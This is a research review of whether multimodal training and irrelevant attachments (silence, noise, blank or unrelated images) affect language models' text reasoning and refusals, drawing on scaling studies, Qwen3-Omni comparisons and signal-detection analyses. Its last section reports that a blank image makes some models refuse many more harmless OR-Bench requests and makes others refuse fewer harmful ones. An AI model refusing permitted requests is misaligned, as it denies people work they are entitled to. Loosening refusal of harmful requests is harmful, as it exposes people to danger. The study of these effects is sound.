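| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 1.3 |

Suppose a text-only run uses 100 units of text. At a ratio of 0.3, a multimodal run can match its text loss with 89.9 units of text and 27.0 units of multimodal data, or 116.9 in total. The 27.0 units of multimodal data replaced 10.1 units of text, so each replaced about 0.37 units. At a ratio of 0.1, each replaces about half a unit. Multimodal data therefore helps reduce text loss, but it is a poor substitute for text and a worse one as its share grows. Some of its value presumably comes from the words in the captions.

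With total computation fixed at 100 units, a multimodal run at a ratio of 0.3 would reach the same text loss as a text-only run using about 86 units. Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so if β is about 0.2, the value in the team's later work, losing those 14 units raises the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) by only about 3%.

The test scores roughly agree. After 250 billion tokens in total, the largest text-only model averaged 44.8%, and the multimodal models averaged 44.5%, 44.1% and 44.4% in order of increasing image data. By then, the model with the most image data had trained on only about 192 billion tokens of text. Comparing unfinished runs is fair here because the team kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so a checkpoint partway through is much like the end of a shorter run.

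The rule compares the best model size at each budget, so a developer who has already fixed the size may not recover the loss. It also covers ratios only up to 0.3, while the main training stage of Qwen3.8-Omni had a ratio of about 1.3. The fit doesn't show how the loss grows at ratios that high.

### Replacing the pictures with padding

*More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by some of the same researchers, separates the effect of images from that of the accompanying text. The researchers trained a pair of models at each of the six sizes, with r fixed at 0.3. One model in each pair received the images as usual, while the other received the same meaningless padding token in place of every image patch. Both got the same captions and plain text in the same order, with the same sequence lengths and training settings.

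On plain text, the padding models' loss differed from the image models' by between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%. The content of the pictures therefore made almost no difference to how well the models predicted plain text overall. The image models did learn to use the pictures, because on text that accompanies images, the padding models' loss was about 3% higher at the smallest training budgets and 8% higher at the largest.

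The padding controls for the captions and the extra training. Any harm from the captions themselves would affect both models in a pair equally, so the comparison can't detect it. It also can't measure the effect of spending computation on image positions, because both models spend the same amount.

Combining the two studies fills part of the gap. On the 15 general text tests they share, the largest text-only model averages 45.4%, the padding model 45.8% and the image model 46.3%, so the average does not fall at either step. The second study adds a useful control, but it does not replicate the first, because the image model's scores are nearly identical to those of the earlier study's r = 0.3 model and appear to come from the same training run.

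The two models also differed more on some individual tests than they did on average. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the image model scored 40.8% and the padding model 45.0%. On SIQA, the test about social situations, the image model scored 4.3 points higher.

The SIQA results are weak evidence that training on images helps with social questions. The largest image model beat the matching padding model at all 13 checkpoints during training, by 3.7 points on average, but checkpoints from one run share the same history, so they can't replace several independent runs. The largest padding model was probably unlucky on this test. The largest text-only model also beat it, by 1.6 points, and at three of the five smaller sizes the padding model outscored the image model by up to 2.8 points.

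Neither study measured confidence calibration, but the text loss is indirect evidence about it. Loss rises sharply when a model is confident and wrong, so a badly overconfident model would normally have a higher loss. The near-identical losses therefore make severe damage to the calibration of next-token probabilities unlikely. They don't rule out damage to the confidence a model states in words, which depends heavily on later training. The evidence also applies only to text on its own, since neither study tested text questions with a blank image attached.

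### Better at some spatial problems in words

Images might still improve particular text skills, much as the early VLMs gained on CommonsenseQA, and spatial reasoning is the best candidate. In the first study, the multimodal models with the most image data beat the text-only models on SpatialEval at five of the six sizes. Wu and colleagues describe the advantage as growing with model size, but the differences in final scores don't increase steadily. From the smallest model to the largest, they are −0.3, +2.3, +6.0, +9.1, +0.4 and +5.5 points.

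The padding study tested this more thoroughly, with 15 sets of spatial problems in six groups, all given as text. The table shows the results for the largest models. The last column is the image model's average lead across the 13 checkpoints.

| Group | Padding | Images | Average lead during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization (which object is where) | 33.5 | 40.0 | 2.9 |
| Navigation (following routes) | 42.0 | 44.6 | 3.0 |
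| Symbolic planning (stacking blocks) | 21.0 | 27.6 | 5.2 |
| Spatial relations (left of, north of) | 41.2 | 44.0 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Geometry | 44.0 | 48.1 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Physical commonsense | 57.5 | 61.2 | within 0.6 of zero |
| Average of the groups | 39.9 | 44.3 | 1.9 |

The final lead of 4.4 points overstates the gain. The lead was 2.4 points at the previous checkpoint, and the padding model was very slightly ahead at three checkpoints in the middle of training. Across the smaller sizes, the lead ranges from about zero to 3.6 points. A gain of around 2 points seems a fairer estimate, though it is also based on single runs.

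Wu and colleagues suggest that pictures help most when a problem requires tracking an arrangement of objects or updating it step by step. The planning test, Blocksworld, is such a problem. The model starts with separate blocks and must write out every move needed to build a given tower. Any illegal move, such as picking up a block with another on top of it, makes the answer wrong.

The image model was less likely than the padding model to stop too early, but more likely to make an illegal move. With four attempts at each of 491 problems, the padding model produced 1,121 plans that were legal but didn't build the tower, and 73% of those had too few moves to build it. The image model produced 523 such plans, 44% of them too short, but it made an illegal move in 882 attempts, about twice as many as the padding model. In one ten-block problem, the padding model's first answer stacked only three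 blocks, two of them in the wrong place, while the image model finished the tower on all four attempts. Part of the image model's advantage could therefore come from a tendency to write longer answers, which isn't a spatial skill.

Correct answers don't always reflect sound reasoning either. The team read all 12 models' first responses to eight problems, mostly spatial questions with short answers. Of the 27 responses with accepted answers, only 13 had a consistent derivation, and nine contained a substantive error. In one case, the image model was tracing a route and named the correct destination even though it had replaced a move down with a move right and confused several locations.

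### Captions and shared weights

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether captions do harm by varying the kind of visual data. Their models learn to generate images as well as text. They trained a baseline on 520 billion tokens of text, and trained other models on the same text plus about 520 billion multimodal tokens. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

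On ordinary web text, adding raw video without any words gave perplexity equal to the baseline's or slightly better. Adding captioned images from the web gave the worst perplexity. A mixture of video, captioned images and videos labeled with actions was only slightly worse than the baseline. If pixels themselves interfered with language, adding video should have worsened perplexity too.

Tong and colleagues think the problem is that captions differ from ordinary text, so learning to predict them shifts the model's language away from it. To check this, they measured how far three sets of captions were from the web text in an embedding space. Perplexity was worse with the two more distant sets, one of which was written by a model. Three data sets are too few to establish a relationship, especially since one also contains different pictures, but the idea is consistent with the padding result,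 where any harm from captions would cancel out.

The team also tested the models on a collection of in-house notes that were less like the training text. Every multimodal mixture did worse on these notes, relative to the baseline, than it had on web text. The effect was small, but it matters for a judge, which often has to assess writing unlike most web text.

The architecture can also hurt performance on text. In a standard transformer, text and image tokens go through the same feed-forward weights. Tong and colleagues gave each kind of token its own feed-forward weights, so the two kinds shared only the attention weights. In one comparison, this lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1 with no increase in computation. They used separate weights by default, including in the video experiment, so video might do more harm in a model that shares all its weights.

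A mixture-of-experts model can learn this kind of separation by itself. In one that the team examined after training, most experts handled mainly text, and experts for images or for both became more common in the later layers. The models in both Wu studies also use experts, which may be one reason images harmed them so little. The LLaVA models, which lost arithmetic skill in tuning, had no such separation.

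Tong and colleagues also compared models at equal computation. Among dense models, which use all of their weights for every token, the multimodal model did slightly better on web text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6 for the text-only model. Among mixtures of experts, the text-only model did slightly better, with 12.0 against 12.3. Both gaps are about 0.02 in loss. The dense result is surprising because the compensation rule implies that the text-only model should win when computation is equal. A gap this small could come from the choice of model sizes or from chance, so it seems safer to treat both comparisons as near ties.

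### Matched models at Qwen

The from-scratch models are all much weaker at text than the models people use. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares more capable models. Qwen trained a text model, a vision-language model and a combined model that also takes audio, each with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The combined model used the same text as the text model and the same visual data as the vision-language model, with matching training schedules. These are some of the scores before instruction tuning.

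| Test | Text model | Vision-language model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.2 | – | 81.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 38.2 | – | 40.1 |
| BBH | 83.8 | – | 83.5 |
| GSM8K | 90.8 | – | 91.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.8 | – | 60.4 |
| EvalPlus (short programs) | 69.7 | – | 74.0 |
| MultiPL-E (programs in several languages) | 65.8 | – | 64.8 |
| MMMU (college questions with images) | – | 57.2 | 59.3 |
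| MMStar (questions about images) | – | 67.2 | 69.6 |
| RealWorldQA (questions about photographs) | – | 74.0 | 71.9 |

Across all 13 text tests, the combined model scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one. It was 0.7 points ahead on average, and half of that lead came from EvalPlus. Despite this lead, Xu and colleagues report no measurable gain or loss in language ability from adding images or sound.

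This result is encouraging, but Qwen was testing its own recipe, and it isn't quite a test of training from scratch. Qwen3-Omni's language model began with the weights of Qwen3, a finished text model, and Qwen then trained it on roughly 2 trillion tokens, about a quarter of them text. The result therefore suggests that a developer can also avoid forgetting when adding images to an existing model, if the added training includes enough text. Xu and colleagues describe the training computation as exactly matched, but the combined model learned from more kinds of data, so the match must apply to each kind separately. The comparison shows what happens when the text training is equal, but not whether a text model trained with the same total computation would have been better.

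The vision-language model has no text scores, so the effects of images and audio on text can't be separated.

The parity also disappears in the models that Qwen released. After instruction tuning, the version of Qwen3-Omni that answers directly scored lower than the comparable text-only Qwen3 on 10 of 11 text tests, by 3.5 points on average. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it scored 76.0%, compared with 90.0% for the text-only model. It scored higher only on AIME-25, by 3.7 points. The version that reasons at length scored lower on 11 of 12 tests, by 3.7 points on average, and by 11.3 points on AIME-25. Xu and colleagues call the released models' text abilities "on par with" those of the text-only models, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

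The gap may come from instruction tuning rather than directly from images and audio. Instruction tuning had to teach Qwen3-Omni to hold conversations about text, pictures and sound, while the text-only models went through a different process. A developer might close the gap by using more text in that last stage. But anyone choosing a model to grade answers will use a released version, and models that score equally before instruction tuning may not score equally after it. Xu and colleagues' text tests don't include grading other models' answers, so the size of the gap on that task is unknown.

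## Silence, noise and blank images in text reasoning tests

Attaching a silent recording or an irrelevant picture to a text question can change a multimodal model's answer. In one study, adding five seconds of silence changed whether a small audio model was right on about 10% of arithmetic problems, although its overall score stayed exactly the same. The study did not report how many answers change when the model runs again on the same input, so it is unclear how many of these changes the silence caused. Photographs and screenshots can cause larger losses in accuracy.

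### Building a blank-input control

In a test for interference, only the attachment should change, not the wording or the decoding settings. Different attachments rule out different explanations.

| What the model receives | What it helps to test | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | How well the model does with nothing attached | Some models can't run without an image |
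| A white, black or grey image | Whether image tokens matter when the picture is empty | A plain square is an unusual picture, and the model may treat it as a failed upload |
| Random pixels | Whether the effect depends on the picture being uniform | Pure noise is unlike almost anything in the training data |
| A photograph from another question | Whether recognizable content distracts more than an empty picture | The photograph may bear on the question by accident |
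| Silence | Whether audio tokens matter when there is nothing to hear | The model may treat it as a failed recording |
| Neutral text with as many tokens as the image | Whether a longer prompt is enough to cause the effect | Text doesn't go through the image encoder |

The attachments should also be the same size. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding the first irrelevant object to a picture also enlarged the picture, raising the image's share of the tokens from 8.8% to 13.3%. The image's share of the model's attention doubled from about 1% to 2%, but adding more objects to the same enlarged canvas did not raise it further. If the test had stopped at one object, readers could easily have attributed the whole increase to that object.

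### Two uses that call for opposite results

Researchers use these controls to find out whether a visual question needs its picture, in which case accuracy should fall when they take the picture away. They also use them to find out whether a picture disturbs a text question, in which case accuracy should stay the same when they add one. (The padding tokens that Wu and colleagues used in place of image patches apply the same idea during training.)

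Models can answer many visual questions without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of visual benchmarks, and they scored 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), 46% of 4,751 visual questions were answered correctly by at least one of five models without the image.

The 46% figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how many questions can be answered without the image. If five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one of them will be right 76% of the time. The accuracy gained by adding the image is more informative. It ranged from 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, to 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about documents.

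Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, reduce the role of luck by blurring each image in seven steps and counting an answer as insensitive to the lost detail only if it never changes. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would match its original answer at all seven steps less than 1% of the time. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, about half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. However, this method can't rule out a fixed habit, because an answer could also stay the same if the model always says yes when it can't see.

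### A missing image and a meaningless one can have different effects

These controls can produce very different results, depending on how they degrade the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on POPE, another set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, where guessing gives 50%. The models scored 50% to 57% with no image and 76% to 81% with 75% of the image blacked out. Part of this gap must come from the quarter of the picture that was still visible, so a mostly black image is not a substitute for a blank one.

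The models' use of an "unknown" option is harder to explain that way. When Lan and colleagues offered this option, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B never chose it if there was no image. They chose it 81% and 78% of the time when the image was 75% noise, but only 5% and 9% of the time when 75% of the image was blacked out. The other five models seldom chose it under any condition. A test of whether a model abstains when it can't see could therefore give opposite results depending on whether the researcher removes the image or adds noise to it.

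*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores with no image, a white image and a noise image into one baseline, which can make real images look more useful than they are. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 42% with no image, 42% with a white image and 36% with noise, for an average of 40%. If a real image raises the score to 43%, it seems to add 3 points, but it adds only 1 over the question alone.

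*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 13 models. The median loss relative to text alone was 5.0 points with an image from another question and 2.1 points with noise. The questions originally came with pictures, so a model that relied on the wrong picture may have been doing what the question seemed to ask. The 5-point loss is therefore weaker evidence of interference than a similar loss on questions that never mention a picture.

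### Silence added to arithmetic and science questions

*When Silence Matters* tests six open audio models on text-only questions from GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions harder than ARC-Easy. The models answered the questions with no audio, with five seconds of silence, with five seconds of quiet random noise, and with real sounds from the FSD50K library, which includes music and environmental sounds. The models were Qwen2.5-Omni (3 and 7 billion parameters), Voxtral (3 and 24 billion), Phi-4-multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

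Accuracy dropped slightly across models and tests, with the largest drops on MMLU. In each model family, the larger version lost less accuracy and changed fewer answers, but this comparison covers only two pairs of models. Size also isn't the only factor, since Qwen2.5-Omni was steadier than other models of similar size.

Accuracy on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge fell and more answers changed as the researchers extended the silence or noise from 1 to 30 seconds. The same happened when they raised the noise from −60 to −20 decibels relative to the loudest level a digital recording can hold, a hundredfold increase in amplitude.

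The noise recordings used to test loudness all lasted five seconds, so prompt length can't explain why the louder ones did more harm. Prompt length could explain the effect of duration, since longer recordings take more tokens and the study had no condition with filler text.

#### Counting the answers that change

To separate harm from repair, the influence rate has to be split by direction. Let N be the number of questions, n_ci the number of answers that go from correct to incorrect when the sound is present, and n_ic the number that go from incorrect to correct. Then:

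influence rate = (n_ci + n_ic) / N

change in accuracy = (n_ic − n_ci) / N

Subtracting the change in accuracy from the influence rate and halving the result gives the share of answers that became wrong. Adding the two figures and halving the result gives the share that became right. Here are two cases with silence.

| | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K | Phi-4-multimodal on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
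| Accuracy with text alone | 79.15% | 78.84% |
| Accuracy with silence | 79.15% | 76.28% |
| Influence rate | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Newly wrong | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Newly right | 5.1% | 6.6% |

On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, Qwen lost 67 correct answers and gained 67, so accuracy alone would not show that silence had any effect. On the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, Phi-4 lost 107 correct answers and gained 77. The net loss of 30 is about 2.2 standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that silence made Phi-4 worse on this test.

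With silence added, Qwen also correctly answered 24% of the problems it had previously got wrong, while it failed only 6% of those it had previously got right. Silence contains no arithmetic, so the corrections can't have come from useful information in the audio. Most likely, these were problems where Qwen was already liable to give either a right or a wrong answer.

### How many answers would change anyway?

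If many questions are that finely balanced, some answers might change even when the model receives the same input twice. *When Silence Matters* doesn't report a second run with text alone, so it can't separate these changes from the effect of the sound.

The Voxtral models generated text with a little randomness, so some of their answers would almost certainly change between runs. The other models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Their output can still differ between runs, because rounding errors can depend on what else the computer is processing, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. One different word early in a long solution can then lead to a different answer.

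Repeated runs can still agree closely overall. In their study of how a blank image affects refusals, Zhang and colleagues repeated both the text-only and the blank-image runs. Their measure of the image's effect changed by at most 0.05 in 14 of the 15 settings and by 0.08 in the other. But the measure summarizes many requests, so changes on individual requests could have canceled out.

The audio study reports how many answers changed between a silent recording and a noise recording of the same length. Both are meaningless, so this comparison partly substitutes for a repeat run.

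| Model and test | Changed between text alone and silence | Changed between silence and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, GSM8K | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 15.7% | 11.3% |

Swapping one meaningless sound for another changed more than half as many answers as adding silence did. This suggests that much of the influence rate comes from a general sensitivity to small input changes. A small change to the text can have as much effect as added audio. Adding one sentence of instructions without any sound lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by 1.4 points, while silence alone left it unchanged.

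A better baseline would include a repeat of the text-only run and a run with a trivial change to the wording. The second run would show whether adding sound does more harm than other small disturbances.

The study's temperature results need the same baseline. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words, and the influence rate on GSM8K rose sharply with it. Two text-only runs would also disagree more at a high temperature, so the rise alone is weak evidence that audio interferes. Accuracy also fell faster with audio than without it, which is stronger evidence because greater randomness alone would affect both conditions.

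### Instructions and majority voting

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the sound. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Phi-4-multimodal by putting "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information" before every question in GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, with each of the three kinds of sound. The influence rate fell in 7 of the 12 comparisons and rose in 5.

Steadier answers weren't necessarily more accurate. The instruction cut the share of Phi-4's ARC-Challenge answers that changed when silence was added from 15.7% to 11.0%, but the model's accuracy with silence stayed at about 76%. The instruction also doesn't specify which input is useful, so directly telling the model to ignore the recording might work better.

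Majority voting, also called self-consistency, had a stronger effect. The model answers each question eight times with some randomness, and the most common answer is taken as final. The next table compares the losses with a single answer and with a vote, each relative to text alone with the same method.

| Model, test and sound | Influence rate, single answer | Influence rate, vote | Loss in points, single answer | Loss in points, vote |
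|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K, silence | 10.2% | 4.3% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge, silence | 9.0% | 5.5% | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4, GSM8K, silence | 13.0% | 6.4% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Phi-4, ARC-Challenge, silence | 15.7% | 10.8% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Phi-4, ARC-Challenge, real sounds | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4 | 7.5 |

Voting reduced the influence rate in all 12 comparisons, but the loss of accuracy grew in 9 of them because voting helped more when there was no sound. Voting raised Phi-4's ARC-Challenge score by 4.9 points with text alone, but by only 0.8 points with real sounds.

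Voting removed most of the chance corrections that real sounds caused in Phi-4's ARC-Challenge answers, but it did not reduce the new errors. With single answers, the sounds made 115 answers newly wrong and 75 newly right. With voting, they made 119 newly wrong and 31 newly right.

The results after voting are also some of the best evidence that the harm is real. Voting averages out much of the random variation, so changes that remain are more likely to reflect a shift in the model's usual answer. When silence was added, Phi-4's net loss on ARC-Challenge was about 4.3 standard errors after voting, compared with 2.2 for single answers.

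Using voting as a remedy means generating eight answers instead of one. If the task doesn't need the recording, removing it takes less computation and gives the full benefit of voting.

### Irrelevant pictures in text questions

Few equivalent tests use images. The most complete comparisons of text alone and text with a blank image measure refusals and word ratings, not reasoning. The closest studies of reasoning each lack part of the test design.

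In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 VLMs text questions from OpenBookQA and MMLU and attached random pixels, a black or white image, or an unrelated photograph. These are some of the OpenBookQA scores.

| Model | Random pixels | Black | White | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-2B | 46.3 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
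| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.6 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 89.2 |

All 15 models scored lowest with the photograph on both tests. On average, they scored 4.6 points lower with a photograph than with a white image on OpenBookQA, and 2.0 points lower on MMLU. On OpenBookQA, scores were about 1 point lower with random pixels than with a white image, and scores with a black image and a white image never differed by more than 1.1 points.

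Cai and colleagues don't report a run with no image. They use random pixels as the undisturbed baseline, so their results rank the attachments but don't show whether a white image does any harm. The sizes of some effects are also uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 77.5% with a photograph instead of 80.9%, a much bigger difference than the reported variation between runs.

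Screenshots of phone apps lowered accuracy more than photographs did. When a screenshot replaced random pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 85.9% to 69.3% on OpenBookQA and from 69.3% to 57.0% on MMLU. Screenshots contain words, which may interfere with the model's reading of the question. This could matter for models that operate computers, since they receive screenshots all the time.

Cai and colleagues also told the models to think step by step, which lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy with and without the photograph. But their prompt began with a question about what information the image provides, which directed the model to the distraction. R1-OneVision-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training in reasoning, provides a fairer test. Replacing random pixels with a photograph lowered its accuracy on OpenBookQA by 3.6 points, compared with 8.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same table.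 Both models scored about 77.5% with the photograph, because the reasoning model had scored lower with random pixels. Its reasoning may have made it less distractible without making it more accurate.

Training helped more. Cai and colleagues trained the models on questions with irrelevant attachments and penalized them for answering differently when the attachment changed. On ARC-Challenge, which they kept out of the training, screenshots then lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 6.0. The training also slightly reduced the model's accuracy with random pixels, from 85.6% to 84.1%.

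### Which answers change?

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do include a text-only run in *MoGround*, but they use real images instead of blank ones. They gave seven open VLMs reading comprehension questions from RACE-High, first alone and then with an image whose caption resembled the question's text. They had already excluded images whose captions gave away or contradicted the answer.

With the image added, models got wrong between 0.7% and 8.8% of the questions they had answered correctly from the text alone. The rate was lowest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and highest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weakest of the seven at reading text. On an easier set, where every model scored about 99% or more, almost no answers changed.

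By the same measure, adding silence made 6.4% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's correct answers on GSM8K wrong, and 11.6% of Phi-4's on ARC-Challenge. This doesn't mean sound is more distracting than pictures, because Zhou and colleagues take the most probable option letter in a single step, which leaves no written solution in which a small change can grow.

Their results also support the idea that borderline answers are the ones that change. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and type of input, the percentage of correct answers that became wrong was roughly 27 minus 0.26 times the model's percentage accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time would lose about 9% of its correct answers, and one that is right 95% of the time would lose about 2%.

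A more direct test used visual questions with an irrelevant caption attached. It measured how far the correct option led the next best one before the caption was added. When an answer that later changed was compared with one that didn't, the one that changed had the smaller lead about 87% of the time on the main set of questions and 92% on a harder set. A user could apply the same check to text questions and treat answers with narrow leads as unreliable, whether or not anything is attached.

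To control for length, Zhou and colleagues also replaced the captions with equally long text, including filler with no content. Fewer answers changed, so the captions' content mattered, not just their length. Telling the model that the caption might be irrelevant didn't help, and on two of three sets of questions it slightly increased the number of answers that changed.

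## A blank image changes how often models refuse

In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues found that attaching a blank white image to requests changed how often most of the open models they tested refused, even though such an image gives a model no reason to judge the text differently. Some models refused more requests, both harmless and harmful, and others refused fewer of both. An earlier study had concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text, but its figures show a similar effect in several models.

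### Sensitivity and threshold

A model may start refusing more harmful requests because it has become better at recognizing them or because it is refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by treating the model as if it gave every request a score and refused whenever the score passed a cut-off. The scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the sensitivity d' as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and the threshold c as the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them.

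Nobody observes these scores, but refusal rates are enough to estimate both quantities. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F the share of harmless ones. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A lower c means that the model refuses more. Zhang and colleagues report the threshold shift, which is c with text alone minus c with the image, so a positive shift means that the model refuses more with the image. They add 0.5 to each refusal count and 1 to each total because z is infinite at 0% and 100%.

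Here is the calculation for Qwen3-VL-2B, without that small correction.

| | Text alone | With a white image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (F) | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| Harmful requests refused (H) | 90.1% | 96.8% |
| z(F) | −0.25 | 0.65 |
| z(H) | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Threshold c | −0.52 | −1.25 |

The threshold shift is 0.73. In standard deviations, refusals rose by 0.90 for harmless requests and 0.56 for harmful ones. The gap is much wider in percentage points, where the increase was five times as large for harmless requests, because refusals of harmful requests had little room to rise.

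If the image had moved only the threshold, d' would still be 1.54, and the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. It refused 74% and 97%. So the image mostly made the model stricter, but the model's refusals also became a somewhat worse guide to which requests were harmful.

### Results for 22 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open models from nine families. They tested five of these with reasoning mode both on and off, which makes 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. They included 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful ones. Each model received every request in four versions: alone, with a white image, with a photograph, and with neutral filler text. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, classified each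 answer as a refusal or not.

The white image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 settings, meaning that the 95% interval for the shift excluded zero. The threshold became stricter in ten of them and looser in seven.

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in d' | Harmless refused (%), text → image | Harmful refused (%), text → image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 5.8 → 23.0 | 71.0 → 89.2 |
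| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 4.5 → 15.6 | 76.9 → 92.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 50.3 → 77.6 | 96.9 → 98.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 56.8 → 71.9 | 87.2 → 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | +0.09 | +0.08 | 40.6 → 42.5 | 97.1 → 97.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 3.6 → 4.2 | 48.2 → 23.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 50.8 → 27.8 | 97.5 → 93.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 20.9 → 4.8 | 61.8 → 29.3 |
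| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 22.9 → 3.0 | 90.7 → 71.0 |

The result doesn't depend much on which model labeled the answers. Labels from a second model, Llama-3-70B, matched 95.3% of the originals, and the shifts calculated from them had a correlation of 0.99 with the original shifts. The result also doesn't depend on assuming bell curves. In all 14 settings where the image clearly changed how often models refused both harmless and harmful requests, the two refusal rates moved in the same direction.

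Even when the refusal rate shifts a lot, individual requests can change in opposite directions. The published log odds imply that the image made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse about 490 harmless requests it had answered before, and answer about 40 it had refused.

### Is it only the threshold?

By the same test of whether the interval excludes zero, d' fell in 8 settings, rose in 3 and showed no clear change in 11. Those 11 results are weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Under the formulas for d' and c, the standard error of a change in d' is twice that of a change in c, so the study could easily have missed moderate changes in sensitivity.

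In Pixtral-12B, the white image mainly reduced sensitivity (d'), the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The model refused half as many harmful requests as before, but slightly more harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues count this among the looser settings, but a lower willingness to refuse does not account for most of the change. In 14 of the 17 settings with a clear shift, however, the refusal threshold moved further than d' did.

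Some of the changes in d' could come from the method, because the formulas assume that both bell curves have the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads when it applied the theory to whether models' answers were correct. If the scores of harmful requests are more spread out than those of harmless ones, lowering the threshold moves z(H) less than z(F), and d' falls even if the model separates the requests as well as before. That could account for the fall in Qwen3-VL-2B. Unequal spread can't be the whole explanation, though, because d' would then fall in every stricter setting and rise in every looser one, and it did so in only 9 of the 17.

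Changes meant to affect only a model's bias also tend to affect d' a little. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that such changes moved d' by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. By that standard, the change of 0.02 in Gemma-3-12B is negligible, but the changes of 0.47 in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 0.75 in Pixtral are not.

The white image shifted the threshold by an average of 0.42, counting shifts in both directions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the same formulas to study the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Across 13 models, the average threshold was 0.30 under instructions to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 under instructions to answer directly, a difference of 0.25. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is loose, but a white image seems to move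 the threshold at least as far as instructions about refusal do. The instructions moved the threshold in the same direction in all 13 models, while the effect of the image differs from model to model.

### Photographs and filler text

Replacing the white image with a photograph gave similar shifts. Across the 22 settings, the shifts from the white image correlated at 0.97 with those from a single photograph and at 0.93 with those from a set of twenty photographs. The exceptions include Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by 0.64 with the white image but only 0.12 with the twenty photographs. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off barely shifted with the white image but became much looser with photographs.

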